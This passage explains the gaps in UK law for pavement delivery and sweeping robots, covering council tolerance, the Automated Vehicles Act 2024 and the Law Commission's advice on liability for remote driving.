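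Starship has nevertheless delivered in Milton Keynes since 2018 with the council's cooperation, and Deliveroo's plans with Coco cover several more places. Councils cannot suspend a national offence, so the companies rely on the authorities not to enforce the old rule against them. This reliance gives councils some bargaining power, since few companies would stay where the council objected. No statute sets a speed limit for delivery robots, requires a stop button or obliges anyone to monitor them. Sweeping robots have a clearer legal basis, because the Highways Act 1980 lets local authorities use vehicles on pavements to clean them.

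In 2022 the British government announced a transport bill that would have created a new legal category for slow electric vehicles, but it never introduced the bill. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles and licensing the companies that run them without a responsible person on board. Parliament designed the Act around cars, lorries and buses, and it does little for machines that travel at walking pace among pedestrians.

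In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended banning remote driving from beyond the driver's line of sight on public roads, unless there is a safety driver in the vehicle or the company has special permission. It also advised that remote drivers should not be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection, and that the company should be liable instead. The same division of liability would suit pavement robots, for example when a supervisor approves a crossing seconds before the video freezes.
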